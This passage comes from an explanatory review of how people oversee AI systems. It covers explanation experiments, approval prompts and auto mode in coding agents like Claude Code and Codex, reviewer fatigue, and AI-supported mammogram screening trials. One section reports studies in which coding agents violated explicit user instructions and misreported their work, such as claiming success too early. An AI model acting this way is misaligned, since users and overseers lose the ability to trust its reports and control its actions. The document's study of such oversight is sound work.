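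The explanations had little visible effect. The correlation between seeing one and giving up right answers was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. Perceived transparency was about as closely related to correcting wrong answers (0.174) as to giving up right ones (0.173). The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. Following it more can't be expected to help when the AI is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

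### Explanations that helped people find mistakes

Some written explanations work better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse arguments. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Their accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
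| The AI's probabilities | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and still avoided 47.5% of its wrong ones. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, as she can check a route against a maze. An argument about whether an idea deserves funding is harder to check this way.

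Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed in an earlier LSAT experiment because they were too complicated. The newer result suggests that the wording of an explanation matters as much as the kind of task. It also exposes a weakness in the cost-benefit account, because researchers can explain either success or failure afterwards by saying that the explanation was easy or too hard to check. To test the account fairly, they have to establish beforehand how much effort checking takes, as the maze experiments did by changing the size of the maze.

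Designers can also use people's decisions to improve explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers collected their decisions, built a model to simulate them, and used that model to train a language model to write more useful explanations. People were right 50.2% of the time without explanations, which is no better than guessing, and 63.8% of the time with the trained model's explanations. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

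Using a language model in place of the human participants worked less well, though it would be cheaper. With the untrained explanations, a language model was right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to guessing. The model probably already knew how to recognise AI writing, so its success was weak evidence that the explanations would help anyone else.

### Reading the record of a long task

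An agent that takes dozens of steps usually leaves a record of what it did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such records, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which listed every step along with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive. The person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the record, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

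The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process was reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a step wrong, and people can't see the individual steps in a summary.

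For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful effect. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

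The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The result for confidence is based only on cases where someone missed an error. Still, the combination of quicker reviews and misplaced confidence is worrying.

#### The same facts in a different order

A record normally lists events in the order they happened, but a person who has to approve an action wants to know what it will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting approval requests. The 80 participants made 960 decisions, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. Often the request looked harmless unless the participant also considered earlier steps.

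Participants saw one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's instructions and a chronological log of all earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but connected the relevant steps in one statement of what the action would do. It didn't indicate whether the action was allowed.

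| Display | Unsafe actions refused | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in order of time | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have added a little, but the adjusted result was uncertain, at 7.9 percentage points better than the log (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). The difference in legitimate approvals was also uncertain, but the time saved was clearer, at about five seconds per decision. Like the consequence explanations in the firefighting experiment, these statements may help people refuse or take over the right decisions, but the evidence isn't strong yet.

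Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would be very unusual in practice. If ten in 1,000 were unsafe and people performed as they did in the experiment, those shown the statement of the consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions than those shown the short description. They would also refuse 58 more legitimate ones and, if the median time is treated as an average, take nearly five more hours. The extra safety could be worth the time and mistaken refusals for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. People would probably pay less attention once they had approved a few hundred harmless requests.

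The statements in the experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that has to find these consequences detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statements might easily approve the violations it missed.

### Choosing when to show an explanation

If most explanations aren't worth reading, a designer can show them only in the cases where they are likely to help.

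Giving explanations **on request** takes the least effort, because nobody has to read an explanation they don't want. But people may not ask when they should. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders, with an AI that predicted who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

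People may therefore avoid an explanation even when they have time to read it, because it could tell them something they would rather not know. Chan also found that people undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. A hospital that wants its doctors to notice unfair placements probably shouldn't rely on them to ask for explanations.

One option is for the agent to explain itself only when the person's answer differs from its own. People already seem to read explanations more closely in those cases. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was.

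Suppose a person and an agent answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 questions. If she sees the agent's explanations only when they disagree, and each takes 15 seconds to read, she reads for eight minutes instead of 25. On four questions both will be wrong, and she will see no explanation that might have made her think again. If they tend to make the same mistakes, there will be more such questions.

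**With a forced first answer**, the person must give her own answer before she sees the agent's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Marusich and colleagues cite similar work by Bo and colleagues, in which some measures against over-reliance on language models slowed decisions.

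Matschak and colleagues recommend recording a first answer as a safeguard, but their own participants did this and still abandoned a right answer in about one in 12 cases. Committing to an answer gives a person something to compare with the agent's, but it doesn't show which is right.

The time added by answering first depends on the delegation structure. Under advice, the person has to reach a decision anyway, so answering first adds little. Under approval, she would have to solve every case herself before approving the agent's solution. If solving a case takes 40 seconds and reading a request takes 10, her share of the work would take five times as long. A designer could ask for a first answer in one request out of ten, chosen at random. This would raise her average time from 10 seconds to 14 and still show how often she and the agent disagree.

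## Coding and office agents in everyday use

Asking people to give their own answer first slows approval so that they think harder. The companies that sell coding agents have mostly made approval easier to skip instead. A coding agent edits a software project's files and runs commands on the user's computer, often many times for one request. Its permission settings determine which of these actions need the user's approval, so choosing a setting means choosing a delegation structure.

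The AI company Anthropic describes these settings in the current documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code:

| Setting | What happens before an action | Delegation structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | The agent asks the user before most edits and commands | Approval of each action |
| Accept edits | The agent edits project files freely but asks before most commands | Approval for some actions, supervised autonomy for the rest |
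| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and normally edits nothing until the user agrees | Approval of the plan |
| Auto | A second model checks actions and can block them | Supervised autonomy, with a model doing the approving |
| Bypass | Almost every action goes ahead unchecked | Supervised autonomy |

The user can interrupt the agent under any of these settings. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar setting for Codex, its own agent, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's permissions do stay the same, but the user's role changes a lot, because she no longer consents to each action and sees one only if she happens to look.

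Claude Code used to start in manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users could not start a large task and leave it running unattended. Auto mode became the default for most plans in August 2026 and is now the default for all plans.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

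Users can delegate more to an agent and also interrupt it more, because approval prompts are another way to stop it. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise agents rather than simply stop supervising them.

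The figures leave out refusals, so they don't show that these users supervise as much as before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of requests. At that rate, a user whose turns each contain five actions that need consent would refuse at least one action in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% wouldn't replace all those refusals. Users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found the agent slow or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone.

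The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some of the shift may come from new users having to start in manual mode.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. But if a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting about 31% of sessions, compared with 19% at the 5% rate. The logs don't show whether users were watching during the other turns. If they weren't, they may be slow to take over, as people were in the older automation experiments.

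#### When the agent stops by itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. An agent that decides when to involve the person has some authority over how the work is divided. In the February study, Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation.

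*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a different pattern in almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public software projects who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. These developers may not be typical, and the two studies may have counted questions differently. Auto mode, the newer default, could reduce questions further because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification. But most of these sessions probably took place before August, so auto mode can't explain much of the difference between the studies.

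Users in these sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, far more often than they interrupted it. They therefore exercised most of their control after the agent had acted, and counting only interruptions would miss it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same data. In 38% of 16,118 episodes, the agent had violated an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its work, for instance by claiming success too early. About 90% of episodes required extra effort from developers or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

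In 91% of cases with a solution visible in the log, the developer had needed to correct the agent. This is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counted an episode only if the developer had objected. The violated instructions are more worrying, since a user who has stopped approving actions depends on the agent to follow her earlier instructions.

### Which decisions people keep

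Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each by who made it. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

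Most permission prompts are about execution, which people have largely handed over to agents. For example, a user who wants a working payment page may have firm views about which cards it accepts but no opinion on the command that installs a library.

People who know more about the task hand over longer stretches of work:

| | Novice | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
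| Agent's output per prompt | 600 words | 3,200 words |
| Sessions with verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not programming. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was evidence, such as passing tests.

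Much of the difference in actions seems to come from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the person's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the five-point expertise scale. That compounds to 41% more actions at the highest level than at the lowest (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140% more before adjustment.

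The model's ratings of expertise also come from the sessions themselves, and are based partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A confused request could both make a session go badly and make the user look like a novice, which would make expertise seem to matter more than it does. Still, it is plausible that people who can say precisely what they want can leave an agent alone for longer and know what to do when it gets stuck.

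### What a 97% approval rate means

In its August 2026 account of the new default, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this. If ten in every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A better test of users' review is whether the 30 requests they refuse in every 1,000 include those ten.

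Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Users can clearly refuse, but rejecting a plan is different from rejecting an action. It keeps the agent in planning mode while the user says what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for another draft. Plans also involve the decisions people prefer to make themselves.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that approves commands in auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

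That decline fits fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason dangerous commands got through, because five out of six did even early in the session. The testers worked in a test environment where they couldn't lose their own files, and they knew someone was evaluating them. People may be more careful with their own projects.

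People may also approve a dangerous command because the prompt doesn't show what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts with too little information. These counts don't show which is riskier, because that also depends on how many people use each.

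Users' own accounts suggest both inattention and poor consent prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 people said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope and on whether it fitted the task, but they were often unsure what the agent did behind the scenes. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

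Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or leaving approval to a model did.

#### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by agents. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before being added to a project. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

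The agents may simply have improved. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, the loss of attention through repetition, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would still have commented as much. This argument is weak, because reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better. If the code had improved, we would also expect more approvals to go with fewer comments.

Their comparison with human authors is more useful because it suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But both better agents and less careful review of their work would produce this pattern, and the researchers didn't measure code quality. Planting known errors in a few pull requests, as Anthropic did with commands, would help distinguish the two explanations.

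### Do people get more done?

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, and attributes this to fewer interruptions. That explanation fits the simple model of checking intervals, in which frequent checks added much more time when the person was slow to arrive.

However, these users chose auto mode. Developers with many routine tasks or good automated tests have more reason to choose it, and might have submitted more pull requests anyway. Anthropic could get better evidence from the change of default, because it switched some plans in August and others later. It could compare how output changed among users who got auto mode without asking for it and users not yet switched. Randomly assigning the default would be better still.

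Studies of the agents as a whole have similar limits. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, in which developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI completed more pull requests, and the increase lasted. They also cite Becker and colleagues, who found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down while the developers believed they were working faster. Today's agents are far more capable, but the finding is a reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

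More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, which they attribute to longer queues. If so, automatic approval could move some of the waiting from before each action to after the job is done, and a count of submitted pull requests doesn't measure that later wait.

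Baumann and colleagues compared sessions by how much of the final code the agent wrote:

| | Person wrote all the code | Both wrote code | Agent wrote over 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Median session time per 100 lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Median AI cost per 100 lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Share of the agent's code that users kept | n/a | 56% | 65% |
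| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Sharing the work looks best for speed and cost, but the measured times leave out coding that users did before or after the session. This favours sessions in which users wrote some of the code themselves. Users kept more of the code when the agent wrote nearly all of it, perhaps because the code was better or because they checked it less.

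The security figures may also be misleading. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and the overall rate was only 0.13. For the average to be that low, code written almost entirely by agents can make up only a few per cent of all lines, even though 41% of sessions produced such code. The other sessions must have added far more code. If some of that code came from copied or machine-generated files with few flaws, the human rate looks better than it should.

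### Several agents at once

A person who no longer has to approve actions can run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's staff and outside customers used Codex. During one week of June 2026, about a third of outside users had two or more agents working at the same time at some point, compared with 89% of OpenAI's staff. Among the staff, 29% had five or more running at once.

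The most intensive 1% of OpenAI staff each had agents working for a total of about 71 hours a day. Someone working a ten-hour day could give each hour of agent work at most eight and a half minutes of attention. She can't watch most of what the agents do, so she has to judge their work mainly by its results. OpenAI's staff have training, unlimited use of the tools and colleagues who build them, so the pattern may differ in other workplaces.

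Customers are also handing over bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did.

Many of the newer Codex users are not developers and use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate work. In June 2026, the median employee in OpenAI's legal roles generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. The amount of text an agent generates doesn't show how much useful work it did. Software is easier to check than most office work because people can run it. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved workers time, especially on email. The experiment found little evidence that the tool changed which tasks they did or how many.

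### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied 2,234 people doing an office-like task. They randomly paired each participant with another person or an AI agent, and gave every pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where they could chat, write text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do all of this but not submit an advertisement, so the person made the final decision. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI recognised that it was one.

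According to the October 2026 version, people working with the AI sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were social. They had shifted from writing to giving directions, but by less than the fall in edits suggests. Measured in characters, the AI wrote 58% of the text, while a human partner writes 50% on average by definition.

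People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per worker, but the paper's figures imply that their teams submitted fewer in total, about 5.8 compared with about 7.7 for two people (3.8 each). No one in the experiment worked alone, so we can't tell whether the AI helped or two people got in each other's way. Two people working together also both had to confirm each submission, while someone with an AI partner didn't need its agreement, so part of the per-worker gain may come from removing this approval step.

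Independent raters rated the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. These teams' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no significant overall difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. The agent used GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3, so current systems may not have the same weakness in images.

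Within the human-AI teams, people who left more of the text to the AI submitted fewer advertisements, but their text was rated higher. Ju and Aral suggest that people who delegated more may have been less engaged. The researchers did not assign how much each person delegated, so it is also possible that people who wrote slowly or cared less about the task chose to delegate more.

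## Dividing mammogram reading between radiologists and AI

It is often hard to tell whether an agent's code was right, which makes it hard to tell what developers gain or lose by approving less of it. Mammogram readings are easier to check, because a biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer and cancer registries record the cases that screening missed.

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If the images look suspicious, colleagues often decide in a consensus meeting whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers can give part of this work to an AI and compare the results with normal practice.

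The second reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. European guidelines still recommend it, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

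### Where the AI comes in

In **replacement**, one radiologist and the AI each assess the mammogram. If either flags it, radiologists discuss it and decide. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, this arrangement found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

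England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a test of whether software can replace the second reader.

An AI that does well on old mammograms may need adjusting before it works in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates from past British cases that replacing the second reader with Google's system would cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold for flagging a case.

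In **sorting**, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score, which determines how many radiologists read it. The Swedish MASAI trial used the score to choose between one reader and two. In a Spanish trial, the software labelled low-risk mammograms normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) reported the trial in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, and OncoDaily described it in an article of the same title.

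With a **safety net**, the radiologist reads the mammogram first. If she finds nothing but the AI rates the mammogram highly suspicious, a warning shows her where to look, and she can change her assessment or dismiss the warning. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, which used AI even later. Two or three senior readers reviewed a case if the AI flagged it after the usual readers had decided against recall.

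| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists per 1,000 women, before any consensus meeting | Who decides on recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 2,000 | Radiologists |
| Replacement | 1,000 | Radiologists, but a case needs no discussion if one radiologist and the AI both clear it |
| Sorting in Sweden | About 1,070 | Radiologists |
| Sorting in Spain | About 700 | The AI clears low-risk cases, radiologists decide the rest |
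| Safety net | 2,000, plus a second look after each warning | Radiologists |

Only the Spanish design is full case division, because no radiologist looks at the low-risk mammograms. In ordinary mammograms it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, while the recall rate rose by 1.3%. If that means percentage points, radiologists recalled about eight more women for each additional cancer. Detection and recall rates stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram. A summary on Synapse Social concludes that the trial did not show the strategy to be non-inferior (no worse by more than a set margin) to double reading. The extra recalls may be the reason.

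AI can also help choose which women get extra screening. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not. This is better evidence for giving these women an MRI than for the AI's skill in choosing them, because testing that skill would require a comparison with women chosen in another way.

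### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the images without them.

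The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept them from choosing the easier group, though they still knew which one they were reading.

Most of the figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from the newest report on the trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

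| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women helps explain how. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so a second reading of those mammograms would have found few more. The 1.2% of mammograms with the highest scores contained 56% of the cancers. However, the radiologists knew the scores, and a low score may have made them less likely to notice a cancer.

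Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. If single reading had missed many cancers, the AI group should have had a higher rate of interval cancers. Its rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the limit of 20% higher that the researchers had set in advance, so the trial shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

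Sensitivity was significantly higher, but that result needs some care. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the sensitivities are

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found in that group afterwards. Since the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. All of them count towards sensitivity. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, although none of these were of the lowest grade. Fewer cancers in the AI group at its next screening would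 suggest that the AI helped to find them earlier.

### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' work list and provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software with these features. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it.

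After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, which is not a significant difference.

The safety net accounts for much of the gain:

| Stage | Mammograms in the AI group |
| --- | --- |
| Suspicious enough for a warning | 3,959 |
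| Warning shown, because a radiologist had found nothing | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and about one warning in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, nearly the whole difference between the groups. This count doesn't depend on the comparison with the control group, which makes the result more believable. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' statement that screening would otherwise have missed them seems too strong. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings involved cancer.

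#### How the radiologists' choices biased the comparison

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before opening a mammogram. Some read all the tagged ones with the AI software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software couldn't enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer.

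As a result, the control group got more of the suspicious mammograms. In that group, 46.7% of mammograms had no normal tag, compared with 40.6% in the AI group. The control group had more cancers to find, so a simple comparison would make AI support look less useful than it was.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated the chance that a mammogram's readers would use the AI, given who they were and whether the mammogram had the tag. They then used overlap weighting, in which each mammogram counts in proportion to its chance of having ended up in the other group. Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 tagged and 1,000 untagged mammograms, and use the AI for 80% of the tagged ones and 40% of the others:

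| | With AI | Weight | Weighted total | Without AI | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged normal | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Not tagged | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 600 | 0.4 | 240 |

After weighting, both groups contain the same mix. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI receive little weight because they provide little basis for comparison.

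The adjustment matters most for recalls. Before it, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher than the control group's (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and afterwards it was slightly lower. This change is plausible because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women, but the finding that AI support didn't increase recalls depends on the statistical model.

The tag is also a crude measure of suspicion. Among untagged mammograms, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for a warning, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This could favour the AI group slightly, unless weighting by reader removed the difference. The researchers also tested their method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, though the interval is wide (−9.9% to +11.6%). MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women to groups at random.

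### Fewer readings and faster readings

An AI can save radiologists' time by reducing the number of readings or by making each one quicker. In MASAI, there were 48,444 fewer readings, but the researchers didn't measure time. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, the saving would be about 970 hours. A radiologist who reads alone may take longer because nobody will check her work. But the remaining readings would have to take 79% longer on average to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

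PRAIM didn't reduce the number of readings. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. These times don't show that the tag made radiologists faster, because normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway. The researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group, so they had no comparison.

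They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, which would make the German arrangement similar to the Spanish one. Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings. Among 154,891 tagged mammograms, they would have missed 20 cancers that they did find, but avoided 1,905 recalls. By this estimate, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. For this kind of screening, it seems the ideal allocation rule would leave many of the easy cases to the AI.

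Smaller experiments have had mixed results on whether AI speeds up a reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found that a reading took 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it. They stopped timing when the reader decided whether to flag the mammogram. Their readers also saw every mammogram without AI first, so practice may explain part of the time saved. They cite another study in which the time rose from 63 seconds to 72 with AI. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one with almost no change (146 and 149 seconds).

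### Do AI scores sway radiologists?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
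| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
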